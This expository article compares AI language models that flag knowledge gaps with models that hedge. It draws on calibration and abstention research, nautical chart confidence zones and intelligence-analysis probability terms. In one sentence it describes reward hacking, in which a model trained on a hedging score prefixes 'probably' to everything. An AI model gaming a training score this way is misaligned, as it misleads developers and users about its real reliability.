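# Explicit Refusal to Extrapolate Versus Hedged Answers in AI Language Models

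## What it means for a model to flag a gap or to hedge

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. It can answer almost any question this way, and its answers are just as fluent when its training gave it little or nothing to go on. Researchers call a confident falsehood produced this way a hallucination. To warn the reader, developers can either build the model to stop and signal that it has no answer ("don't know") or let it answer in softer wording ("probably"). These two responses give the reader different information, and a model needs different abilities to get each of them right.

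### One question, four replies

Suppose someone asks a model in what year the public library of a small town opened.

| Reply | Kind of reply |
|---|---|
| "It opened in 1911." | plain answer |
| "It probably opened in 1911." | graded hedge |
| "It opened in 1911. Confidence: 60%." | confidence report |
| "I don't know." | discrete flag |

A graded hedge uses wording such as "probably" or "might" to weaken a claim by degrees while still making it. A model that answers "probably 1911" still gives the reader a year. A confidence report also gives the year, and adds a numerical probability that the answer is correct. Anyone can later check that number against results without first settling what "probably" means. A discrete flag is either present or absent, and when present it means that the model has no adequate basis for an answer, so the reader gets no year.

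Some replies both flag a gap and hedge. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) of research on how models decline to answer, describes "partial abstention", in which a model first states that it cannot answer and then suggests what the answer might be. A user who asked for a year still gets one, so for that user the reply is a hedge, even though it opens with a refusal.

A model that hedges well in words may not be as good at flagging gaps or scoring its own certainty. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, using 450 short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil must be in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the puzzle is undecidable. Of the 450 puzzles, 300 were undecidable. The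 model answered each puzzle in three formats: in its own words, with an instruction to say "I don't know" if the story didn't settle the question, and with a score from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). On the undecidable puzzles, it expressed certainty in 14% of cases when using its own words, 27% when told to say "I don't know" where appropriate, and 80% when giving a score.

The 80% may overstate the gap, because the prompt made the model give its score before its answer, and a 5 could have meant it was certain that the story leaves the question open. But a second experiment also suggests a gap. The researchers amplified 20 internal features (patterns of activity inside the network) that push the model towards words like "might". This turned 32 of 34 wrongly assertive replies into hedges and 30 of 82 wrong commitments into "I don't know", but moved only 1 of 241 overconfident scores below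 5. In this one small model, running without step-by-step reasoning, hedging and flagging share some internal features that barely affect the confidence score.

### Forms of the flag

The simplest flag is a fixed sentence. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a model on logic puzzles to put either a solution or the words "I don't know" between a pair of answer tags. The tags let a program find an abstention without interpreting prose. If a model describes its doubts in free text instead, somebody has to decide whether it has answered.

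A reserved token is a symbol in the model's vocabulary used only to signal a gap. *I Don't Know* (2024) introduced one and adapted the pretraining objective so that the model shifts probability onto this token where it would otherwise predict a wrong word. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Davidov, Cohen and colleagues use a token that also ends the reply, after which a fallback takes over, such as a human expert or a more capable model.

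When software reads a model's output, the model must often return a record with fixed fields instead of prose. One of those fields can hold the flag, for example an "answer found" field set to true or false.

A system can also make this decision separately from the model's wording. In the system that Davidov and colleagues built, a small additional network monitors the model's internal activity during the reply and estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct. If the estimate drops below a set value, the system stops the reply. The user sees a yes-or-no signal, although it comes from a graded estimate. A flag and a hedge therefore differ in what reaches the reader, but not necessarily in what happens inside the system.

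In this comparison with hedging, abstaining means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Wen and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover three cases: the question has no usable answer (it is ambiguous, or beyond what anyone could know), the model's confidence is too low, or answering would conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. Refusing because an answer would be harmful is a separate matter, since hedging the answer, such as by adding "probably" to a dangerous recipe, would not make it safe.

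The two kinds of refusal resemble each other internally as well as on the surface. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared matched requests that a model should decline either because it lacks the knowledge or because compliance would be improper. They found that both kinds share a large internal signal for refusing and that the difference between them emerges mainly in the later layers of the network. A bare "I can't help with that" is therefore a poor flag, because the reader cannot tell whether to look for the answer elsewhere or to stop asking.

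### Known odds and unknown ground

The probability that a fair coin lands heads is 50%. Someone who has never heard of a certain village may also say there is a 50% chance that it had a railway station in 1890, because they have no reason to favour either answer.

The 50% for the coin is based on solid knowledge about coins. Ordinary further inquiry will not improve it, and about half of a hundred tosses will come up heads. The 50% for the village, by contrast, reflects only a lack of reasons to favor either answer. One old timetable could move it close to 0 or 100, and among a hundred such villages, almost any number might have a station. The village question is an uncharted question, meaning one where we lack the evidence to say even how likely an answer is to be right.

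The economist Frank Knight made the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty famous in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He called the first kind "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the second. In one of his examples, two men face an urn of red and black balls. One knows that there are three red balls to every black one, and the other knows only that both colours are present. Knight admits that if the second man has to bet, he must act as though the chances were equal. He also concedes that risk and uncertainty make no difference to conduct in an isolated case, but they do over many cases. For example, a champagne maker can treat burst bottles as a fixed cost only if the rate of breakage is known.

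Daniel Ellsberg thought the difference between known and unknown odds could matter even for a single bet. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most of the people he asked preferred the known urn whether they were betting on red or on black. No single probability of red in the unknown urn can explain both choices, since it would have to be below one half when they bet on red and above one half when they bet on black. The choices are therefore inconsistent under the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, then the dominant theory of rational choice. Ellsberg held that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately.

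However that dispute is resolved, hedge words don't distinguish the coin from the village. They run along a single scale from "almost certainly not" to "almost certainly", and both cases fall in the middle. A reader told "It may have had a station" can't tell whether an hour in an archive would help. A confidence report is more precise but has the same limitation. A discrete flag can mark the village question as different in kind, but only if missing evidence triggers the flag.

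### When abstaining pays

In practice, methods for getting models to abstain typically estimate the model's confidence in its answer, as Wen and colleagues report, and withhold the answer when the estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold should depend on how harmful a mistake would be.

Take a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts λ points for a wrong answer. The number λ is the error penalty. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, then answering earns on average

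$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\,\lambda = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda.$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when this quantity is above 0, which happens when

$$p > t = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With λ = 3, the threshold *t* is 0.75. An answer with a 0.6 probability of being correct then scores 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average, so the model does better to abstain. At a probability of 0.9, the average score is 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = +0.6, so the model does better to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues, who use this score, suggest λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and about 0.99. Grading on accuracy alone is the case where λ = 0 and the threshold is 0, and it rewards guessing because a wrong answer loses no points.

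The rule is much older than language models. Chow described an optimum rule for rejecting doubtful cases in pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It is usually stated with costs instead of points: 0 for a correct classification, 1 for an error and *c* for a rejection. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form for any number of classes, in which the system should reject a case when the probability of the most likely class is at most 1 − *c*. Subtracting each score above from 1 and dividing by 1 + λ converts the points to these costs. The cost of abstaining is then *c* = 1/(1 + λ), so 1 − *c* is λ/(1 + λ), the same threshold as before. A penalty of λ = 3 corresponds to *c* = 0.25.

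*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that, in the two-class case, a system with a penalty *c* of 0.2 for declining to answer only has to determine whether the probability is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Flagging therefore demands less of a model than reporting confidence, because the model only has to place each question on the correct side of one threshold, while a confidence number has to be accurate across the whole scale. The drawback is that someone else chooses the threshold for the reader. A flag that appears below 0.75 withholds answers from a person who would act on 0.6, and it lets through answers that a doctor who needs 0.99 should not use.

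Chow's rule also takes the probabilities as given, but on an uncharted question the probability is missing. If the model falls back on 0.5, as Knight's ignorant man has to, the rule treats the village the same as the coin. The model should abstain on both at λ = 3 and answer both at λ = 0.5, where the threshold is one third. When a threshold decides whether the model flags a question, the flag therefore means "not likely enough to be worth the risk", which is narrower than "no basis for an answer".

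An error rate means little without the coverage, the share of questions that the model answers, because a model that abstains on everything never makes a mistake. Davidov and colleagues tested their cut-off on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, solved 16% of the problems when it answered all of them. When the system let only 10% of the replies through, 64% of those were correct, against 34% for the simpler abstention methods. The remaining answers were much more reliable, but the cut-off also withheld more than half of the model's correct answers, reducing them from 16 to about 6 per 100 problems.

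### Scoring a stated probability

A confidence report needs a different kind of score, one under which the honest number is also the best number to give. Statisticians call such a score a proper scoring rule: on average, it is highest when the speaker reports the true belief. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared error of a stated probability. One takes the difference between the stated probability *q* and the outcome (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if it was not) and squares it. Since this is a penalty, lower is better. If the true probability is *p*, the average penalty is

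$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The reported probability *q* doesn't affect *p*(1 − *p*), and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* equals the true probability *p*. When *p* is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.30 for reporting 1.0, and 0.25 for an overly cautious report of 0.5.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, then at a true probability of 0.7, the honest report of 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a report of 1.0 would receive only 0.30. Training against that penalty would teach a model to claim certainty whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong.

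However, even the Brier score does not distinguish the coin from the village, because a reported probability of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25 in both cases, whatever the outcome.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out correct. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. Hedge words can be tested the same way once writer and reader agree on the number each word stands for. Calibration is less useful than it sounds, though. A model that gets 70 out of 100 questions right and reports 70% confidence on each is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help readers find the 30 mistakes.

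Developers who train a model on any of these scores risk reward hacking, in which the model raises its score through behaviour that the score's designer did not want. For example, a reward that only counted hedge words would favour a model that put "probably" in front of everything, including the answers it never gets wrong.

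## Nautical charts and their zones of confidence

A nautical chart with "depths may be wrong" printed across every sea would be as useless as a model that puts "probably" in front of everything. Some charted depths come from sonar surveys of the whole seabed, while others come from sailors who lowered weighted lines more than a century ago. The national hydrographic offices, which publish official charts, therefore grade their data area by area. They use separate marks for ungraded data and unsurveyed waters. The same chart can contain both graded hedges and discrete flags, and a navigator has to act on both.

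### Six categories

The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), the intergovernmental body that sets standards for charts, requires every part of an electronic chart that shows depths to have a grade called the "category zone of confidence" (CATZOC). The IHO's *Guidelines and Recommendations for Hydrographic Offices for the Allocation of CATZOC/QOBD Values* (2025) list five categories for assessed data and a sixth, U, for unassessed data.

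| Category | On screen | Position error up to | Depth error up to | Search of the seabed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 stars | 5 m + 5% of depth | 0.5 m + 1% of depth | Full, with significant features found and measured |
| A2 | 5 stars | 20 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | Full, with significant features found and measured |
| B | 4 stars | 50 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | Not full; uncharted dangers unlikely but possible |
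| C | 3 stars | 500 m | 2 m + 5% of depth | Not full; expect depth anomalies |
| D | 2 stars | worse than C | worse than C | Not full; expect large depth anomalies |
| U | letter U | unassessed | unassessed | unassessed |

The error limits hold at the 95% level, so about 19 in 20 charted depths should fall within them. They include errors made in drawing the chart as well as errors made at sea. In water shallower than 40 m, a feature is "significant" if it rises more than 2 m above the charted depth.

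An area must meet every condition in a category's row to earn that category. The weakest criterion therefore sets the grade, as the Australian Hydrographic Office's *Paper Nautical Charts* (2026) explains. If a survey ship with excellent positioning runs a single echo sounder along parallel lines, the depths directly beneath its track may be accurate to half a metre. But nobody has searched the strips between the lines, so the area can get no better than B.

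U marks data that nobody has assessed, rather than the lowest quality on this scale. Under the IHO's procedure, an office first checks whether anyone has assessed the data. If nobody has, it gives the area a U and skips the remaining questions about coverage, depth and position. A model that abstains below a confidence threshold does not begin with a check of this kind.

Before the categories existed, paper charts relied on a source diagram, a small inset map that shows when each survey took place, who carried it out, at what scale and sometimes by what method. Navigators had to work out what an 1890 survey, for example, meant for the safety of their ship. Under the category system, an office that holds the survey records makes that judgement using published criteria. When a language model flags its own gaps, by contrast, the same system usually produces both the answer and the assessment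 of its reliability.

However, published criteria don't guarantee uniform grades. For old surveys, an office may know little more than the date. The IHO's *Summary Report on a Survey by the Data Quality Working Group* (2012) cites an earlier study which found that national offices graded such data quite differently. A ship crossing an ocean could therefore pass through areas that share a category but have survey data of very different quality, without the crew knowing. Under the 2025 guidelines, which are meant to reduce these differences, data with incomplete records should get C at best if it came from a single-beam echo sounder, and D if it dates from before the country had such sounders.

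In 2020 the IHO published S-67, a mariners' guide to the zone-of-confidence categories. Only 5% of the world's coastal waters had depth data in the highest category at the time, according to the IHO's *New guide on accuracy of depth information in Electronic Navigational Charts* (2020).

### The same depth in two zones

Take a ship with a draught of 10 m, meaning that its keel lies 10 m below the surface, and a charted depth of 12 m. The chart seems to leave 2 m to spare. (The example ignores tides, waves and the tendency of a moving ship to sink lower in the water.)

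In zone B the permitted depth error is

$$1 + 0.02 \times 12 = 1.24 \text{ m},$$

so the true depth should lie between 10.76 m and 13.24 m. Even at the shallow end of that range, the ship clears the bottom by 0.76 m.

Zone D has no error limit of its own, since its definition says only "worse than ZOC C". The limit for C at this depth is

$$2 + 0.05 \times 12 = 2.6 \text{ m},$$

which already allows a true depth of 9.4 m, too shallow for the ship by 0.6 m. In D the error can be larger still, and nothing on the chart tells the navigator how much larger. The navigator can calculate a safety margin in B but has no figure to put into the calculation in D.

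The zones also indicate how accurate charted positions are. A shoal charted 400 m to one side of the route is safely out of the way in zone B, where it should lie within 50 m of its charted position, but it could be directly ahead in zone D.

The depth limits apply only where surveyors took soundings. A2 and B allow the same error of 1.24 m in this example, but in A2 surveyors also searched the seabed between the soundings. The Australian Hydrographic Office therefore treats seabed coverage as the most important criterion, the one that determines how much clearance a ship should keep. It also advises crews to leave wider margins in C, D and U, and says they may need to slow down, post extra lookouts or send a boat ahead to scout. A model that answers "it probably opened in 1911" gives the reader no comparable guidance on how to handle the uncertainty.

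### Poor, unassessed and unsurveyed

A navigator may distrust a stretch of water for three reasons. A rating of D means that somebody has assessed the data and found them poor. A rating of U means that data exist but nobody has assessed them yet. An unsurveyed area has had no systematic survey. A hydrographic office may be able to resolve a U rating from its own archive, but a D area needs a better survey and an unsurveyed area needs a first one. The unsurveyed area is the closest of the three to an uncharted question, because the office has no evidence from which to estimate even the size of the error.

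In practice the offices blur these distinctions. The standard definition of D covers both poor data and data that nobody can assess because too little information survives. The Australian office also counts unsurveyed areas as D. When the IHO collected the practices of 12 national offices in 2021 and 2022, the United Kingdom and Denmark reported doing the same. Seven of the 12 did not use U, while Finland used U but not D. After the 2011 tsunami, Japan rated the affected waters D until new surveys were complete. The 2025 guidelines prescribe U in that situation, because a disaster can make earlier measurements worthless and leave the current depths unknown.

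This merging matters little to a captain, since the Australian office recommends the same caution in U as in the lowest categories, but it matters much more to a planner deciding where to send a survey ship. Paper charts preserve part of the difference because the Australian office marks unsurveyed areas separately and draws broken depth contours in the rest of D. Developers who give a model a single "I don't know" response merge different kinds of knowledge gaps in the same way.

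The new standard for electronic charts, S-101, adds the label "oceanic" for assessed waters deeper than 200 m that pose no threat to ships on the surface. An error of several metres makes no difference to a ship there. In the scoring rule for abstaining, this means the error penalty λ is almost zero, so there is little reason to withhold a rough figure.

### What mariners made of the stars

In 2011 the IHO's data quality working group sent a questionnaire through the member states to find out how mariners understood and used these marks. More than 600 people replied, and the group analysed 574 replies. Roughly seven in ten respondents had over ten years of experience. The group asked them whether they used the quality information on paper and electronic charts, what particular marks meant, whether they had received enough training and which new designs they would prefer.

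Of the 193 respondents who answered the question about electronic charts, 149 (77%) did not use the zone-of-confidence display. Of 109 mariners whose paper charts had a zone-of-confidence diagram, 82 (75%) used it, about the same share as for the older source diagrams (73%). The IHO concluded that mariners disliked the digital presentation, not the grading itself. It inferred this from how many people used each version, and the comparison somewhat favors paper because only people who said their charts had such a diagram were asked about it. Still, it is hard to attribute so wide a gap to the categories, which were the same in both cases.

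The IHO's 2020 announcement of its guide points to one cause. Navigators have to switch on an extra layer to see the stars, and because it clutters the screen and makes the rest of the chart harder to read, some switch it off again while planning or sailing a route.

The questionnaire also asked respondents who said they understood a mark to explain it, and the group scored their explanations. For the note "unsurveyed", 88% said they understood it, and 94% of those explained it correctly. For "ED", short for "existence doubtful", the figures were 62% and 82%. The 88% and 62% are approximate because the questionnaire asked about several marks in a single question. On electronic charts, no more than 43% claimed to understand any of ten coded data fields, such as HORACC and QUASOU. The scoring was strict and, as the IHO concedes, partly subjective. Only 36% explained "reported" correctly, largely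 because the group rejected any answer that omitted "but not confirmed".

Mariners who ignored the source diagrams most often chose the explanation that they had sailed the same route many times. Among those who wrote in a reason, the most common was that they trusted the charts to be correct. *The Use and Misuse of Nautical Charts*, a hydrographer's column in the trade magazine Hydro International, describes the same attitude. The columnist found that most sailors assume a chart is accurate because a government issued it, and that training colleges teach them to navigate on charts without teaching them where charts fall short. Two thirds of those who answered the IHO's question about training said they had received too little on data quality. People who already trust a document have little reason to look for its warnings, and a polished chart on a computer screen may make them even less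 likely to look.

Crews need not go back to paper charts where the electronic chart shows C or worse, though some who notice the grades think they should. The UK Hydrographic Office, under its brand name Admiralty (2023), explains that both versions use the same data and that the paper chart gives no extra help in working out a safe clearance. The low grade describes the survey, so it applies to both versions. The office also explains that the lowest grade has two stars because a single star could be mistaken for the symbol for a rock.

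Rogier Broekman of the Dutch navy's hydrographic service, who led the working group behind the 2020 guide, says that good data quality means users are well informed about how good the data are, even when the data are poor. A chart of badly surveyed waters can meet that standard, just as a model can be well calibrated while getting many answers wrong.

The working group at first planned to abandon the categories. In Hydro International's *Safe Navigation with Uncertain Hydrographic Data*, its members proposed a single indicator that onboard software would calculate from the survey data and, optionally, the tide and the ship's draught. A navigator could display it as an overlay and open it to inspect the components. Mariners answering the questionnaire had favoured a colour overlay they could switch on when needed. Such an indicator would make the assessment more relevant to the navigator's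 decision, since 12 m of water may be deep enough for a yacht but not for a tanker.

The members also complained that the categories couldn't show when a survey was going out of date. On the Goodwin Sands, off the coast of Kent, a bank moved 1,500 m between two surveys, leaving sand that dried at low tide where the water had been 20 m deep 12 years earlier. The chart's A1 grade correctly described the latest survey, from September 2009. But the sand kept moving, and the grade still indicated that the bank was within about 5 m of its charted position when it was probably hundreds of metres away.

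S-101 ultimately kept the categories, but numbered them from 1 to 6 and added separate fields for position, depth, coverage and expected change. Under the 2025 guidelines, an area drops one level for each survey cycle missed. On a four-year cycle, an A1 area drops to A2 at the start of the fifth year and to B at the start of the ninth. Of the 12 offices in the IHO's comparison, only the Dutch one was already lowering categories as surveys aged.

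### "Existence doubtful"

Mapmakers marked the limits of their knowledge long before they had numerical standards. In 1749 the French cartographer Jean-Baptiste Bourguignon d'Anville left much of the interior of Africa blank on a map, where earlier mapmakers had drawn rivers and kingdoms from hearsay. The astronomer Jacques Cassini had argued in 1722 that it is better to have no idea where we are, and to know it, than to be confident of a false position. An IHO official repeated his remark in the 2020 guide.

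A blank on a chart can also mislead, because readers can easily mistake it for deep, clear water when nobody has surveyed the area. The written note "unsurveyed" removes that ambiguity, which may help explain why so many mariners could say what it meant.

Charts use abbreviations for individual hazards. "PD", for "position doubtful", marks a wreck or shoal that ships have reported in several places but nobody has confirmed in any. The IHO's chart rules define "ED", for "existence doubtful", as a possible danger whose existence nobody has confirmed. But "doubtful" can also mean "improbable", and a captain who reads it that way may sail straight over the spot, while one who reads it as "unconfirmed" has good reason to stay away. ED is a discrete flag if it means "unconfirmed", but a graded hedge if it suggests the water is probably safe.

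The IHO's *Existence Doubtful (ED)* (2014), a paper for one of its chart working groups, contains an argument over how captains interpret the label ED. Rob Heeley of NOAA, which produces US nautical charts, described a scenario in which a professional mariner reports a danger and a cartographer marks it ED because nobody has confirmed it. A month later, the captain of a cruise ship concludes that the office thinks the danger improbable, ignores it, and ends up having to launch the lifeboats. The chair of the data quality group thought this far-fetched and could not see any captain choosing to cross a mark that might endanger the ship. The chair saw this as a reason to drop ED altogether, because if captains avoid the spot either way, the letters add nothing to the plainer "reported".

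The working group kept both marks and asked for clearer definitions. In the IHO's *Existence Doubtful Definition/Guidance* (2018), NOAA proposed using "reported" for a new, unconfirmed danger and ED for a charted danger that is now in doubt but not disproved. Heeley had earlier given an example of the second kind, a wreck charted under 2 m of water that large ships repeatedly pass over unharmed. The proposal separates a lack of evidence from evidence that points towards "no". "I don't know whether there was a station" and "I doubt there was a station" differ in the same way, and intelligence agencies try to preserve this distinction with separate scales for confidence and likelihood.

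### Sandy Island

In 1876 the whaling ship *Velocity* reported an island in the Coral Sea, about 500 km northwest of New Caledonia. *Obituary* (Seton, Williams and colleagues, 2013) traces the island's later history. It appeared on a British Admiralty chart in 1908 as Sandy Island. After ships failed to find it, hydrographic offices added the letters ED, for "existence doubtful". *Existence Doubtful* (Vance, 2020) describes an old chart on a yacht's navigation table that still showed the island as a dotted oval, with the date 1876 and the letters ED. The French office deleted the island in 1974, and the Australian office deleted it in 1985. Soundings in the area had found nothing shallower than 1,488 m.

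The flag let the offices keep a possible danger on nautical charts while the island's existence was uncertain. They removed the island once they had enough evidence that it did not exist.

Scientific maps kept Sandy Island for almost three more decades. While converting paper charts to digital form, a US mapping agency had recorded it as ordinary land, 25 km long and 5 km wide, in a coastline database called the World Vector Shoreline. Researchers around the world then used the database to separate land from sea before processing other measurements. GEBCO, an international project that maps the ocean floor, acknowledges in *"Disappearance" of Sandy Island* that its global model got the island from such coastline data.

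In October 2012 the research vessel *Southern Surveyor* passed the spot. The ship's navigational charts showed deep water, the scientists' maps showed an island, and the crew saw open sea. Some scientists at first defended the island's existence because it appeared in several data sets. Two models of the Earth's surface put it 1 m and 2 m above sea level, and satellite records of sea temperature had a gap there, as they would over land. But Seton and colleagues explain that the processing software had created the gap using the coastline database. The seemingly independent confirmations all came from one digitised outline with no "ED" beside it.

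## Probability words and confidence levels in intelligence reports

In 1951, US intelligence analysts had no numerical definitions for the probability words in their forecasts. That March, they sent policymakers an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. They wrote that it was "impossible to determine" what the Kremlin would do, but that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". This combines an explicit refusal to predict with a hedged forecast, like a language model's answer that begins with "I don't know" and then gives a guess.

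A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the CIA board that had agreed the wording, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. They had all worked on the text and approved it without noticing that they disagreed. Kent recounted the episode in *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964).

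### Kent's table and the "poets"

Kent and another board member, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to tie each phrase to a number. Their first table had 11 levels, more than the evidence behind most forecasts could support, so they cut it to five. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. The levels below "chances about even" were "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%).

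Kent's scale left out "possible". Analysts were to use the word only for something that was neither certain nor ruled out and whose odds they could not estimate. They were never to modify it, because "serious possibility" implies odds when the word should show that the analyst has none. But Kent admitted that in ordinary speech "possible" also means "not very likely", perhaps anything below 40, 30 or 20%. A reader who takes it that way sees a low estimate where the analyst made none, much as a captain may read "existence doubtful" on a chart as "probably not there".

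Many of Kent's colleagues resisted the scheme. He called them "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians". One said that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision, and defended loose phrases such as "may well" as useful. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey from the same year, Wark found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms. Kent eventually gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt a fixed vocabulary.

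### The seven terms of Directive 203

Numerical probabilities remained rare in the decades that followed. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites a review of 379 declassified US estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 4% of them expressed uncertainty in numbers, and 18% did not assess the uncertainty of their forecasts at all. Analysts also lacked a shared vocabulary. When researchers asked 119 CIA analysts to list the probability phrases they used, the analysts gave 170 different ones.

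Pressure for a standard grew after the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021), virtually all intelligence organisations responded by standardising their words instead of switching to numbers. The US standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The directive's current version, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), gives two interchangeable sets of seven probability terms.

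| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The ranges meet at their edges but don't otherwise overlap. Some are wide enough to affect decisions. For example, a reader who should act only above a probability of 0.75 can't tell from "likely" whether to act. The meanings have also shifted since Kent's time. Kent would have called an 83% chance "probable", but the directive calls it "highly probable".

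### Likelihood and confidence

Under Directive 203, analysts can also state a confidence level, which describes how well a judgement is supported, based on the quantity and quality of the sources, the reasoning, and the analysts' understanding of the topic. In the directive's terms, a language model's reported confidence is a likelihood, not a confidence level.

The National Intelligence Council, which produces the US agencies' joint estimates, defines the confidence levels, which the ODNI directive does not. Marchio (2014) reproduces the council's text box of definitions in *If the Weatherman Can*. High confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated well enough for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable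 or fragmentary, or that the analysts have serious concerns about its source.

Suppose a minister receives two forecasts about foreign rockets:

- Country A will likely launch a rocket this month. The analysts have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on one informant whose access nobody has checked.
- There is a roughly even chance that country B's next rocket will reach orbit. The analysts have high confidence in this judgement, because they tracked 40 launches of the same model and 20 failed.

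The forecast for country A gives the higher probability, but a single intercepted message could reverse it. The forecast for country B is about 50%, and another month of spying would probably leave it there. The minister therefore has good reason to order more intelligence on country A, but should prepare for both outcomes in country B. Separate scales for probability and confidence also let an analyst give both the coin and the village railway station a "roughly even chance", with high confidence for the coin and low confidence for the village.

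Probability and confidence are hard to keep separate in practice. A National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019 and released in 2024, describes as nonsensical a low-confidence forecast that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia. Poor evidence can't justify a probability above 95%, so the analyst should have lowered the likelihood to account for weak sources before choosing a confidence level. The paper also found that agencies disagreed on the criteria for each level and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate", so readers learn little from that label about any particular report.

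ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Kent had noticed a similar problem with "we believe it likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, a literal-minded reader could multiply them and get 56%. After complaints from senior officials, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director, ordered in 2013 that confidence and likelihood be stated separately in the President's Daily Brief and the council's reports. ODNI extended the rule to all agencies in 2015, but the National Intelligence University reports that the confusion continued.

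An earlier trial suggests that readers may not have much use for the second scale. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began adding percentages for likelihood and the letters A, B and C for confidence in the sources. Marchio recounts that the agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 (17%) replied. Most of them liked the percentages but few liked the letters, though with so few replies the survey may mostly reflect readers with strong views. The agency dropped the letters and kept the percentages until at least August 1977. Use of the percentages declined after the officials who had pushed for them left, and a 1977 study based on 97 interviews found little demand for them.

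### When the evidence supports no judgement

Directive 203 gives analysts no standard way to say that they cannot estimate a probability for an unfamiliar question. Each of its seven terms stands for a range of probabilities. The nearest substitute is "roughly even chance" with low confidence, which still states odds. ODNI does tell analysts to explain gaps in their knowledge and to work with the people who collect intelligence to fill them. It also tells them not to avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong.

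Individual agencies have tried to provide terms for likelihoods that analysts cannot assess. In the National Intelligence Council's text box, "might" is used when analysts are unable to assess the likelihood. The DIA's 2015 guidance, which Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser reproduce in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), has a group of "undetermined" terms that includes "possible", "may", "do not know" and "unable to assess". Readers without the guidance would recognise the last two as signs that no estimate was made, but would probably take "possible" and "may" for weak hedges. Kent describes an older, clearer code for grading individual reports, which runs from 1 for "confirmed" to 5 for "probably false" and adds a 6 for "cannot be judged".

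Analysts were also under pressure not to flag a question as impossible to estimate. Kent complained that convention forbade it. If analysts tried, officials asked what they were paid for, or threatened to take the question to people who knew less. In scoring terms, these officials deducted points for abstaining instead of scoring it 0. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and abstaining loses 1, answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being correct is above 0.5. If abstaining scores 0, that threshold is 0.75.

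When analysts gave in, they sometimes called the result "intelligence assumptions for planning" instead of an "estimate". Once, they had to produce tables showing how a country might divide a hypothetical stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. They printed a red notice across the tables forbidding their use without the written warnings, in case someone separated the two.

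### What readers take the words to mean

A published list of definitions helps only if readers consult it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested this with 924 volunteers from the general public, about half of them Australian. Each read eight sentences from US intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. One group had no guide to the terms. The others could open a table through a link, hover over the term to see its range, or read the range in brackets after it.

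The researchers divided the overlap between each reader's range and the official one by the total span of the two. For example, a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% shares 10 points with the official range of 5–20%. The two ranges together span 19 points, so the score is 53%.

| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 32% | 59% |
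| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range shown on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

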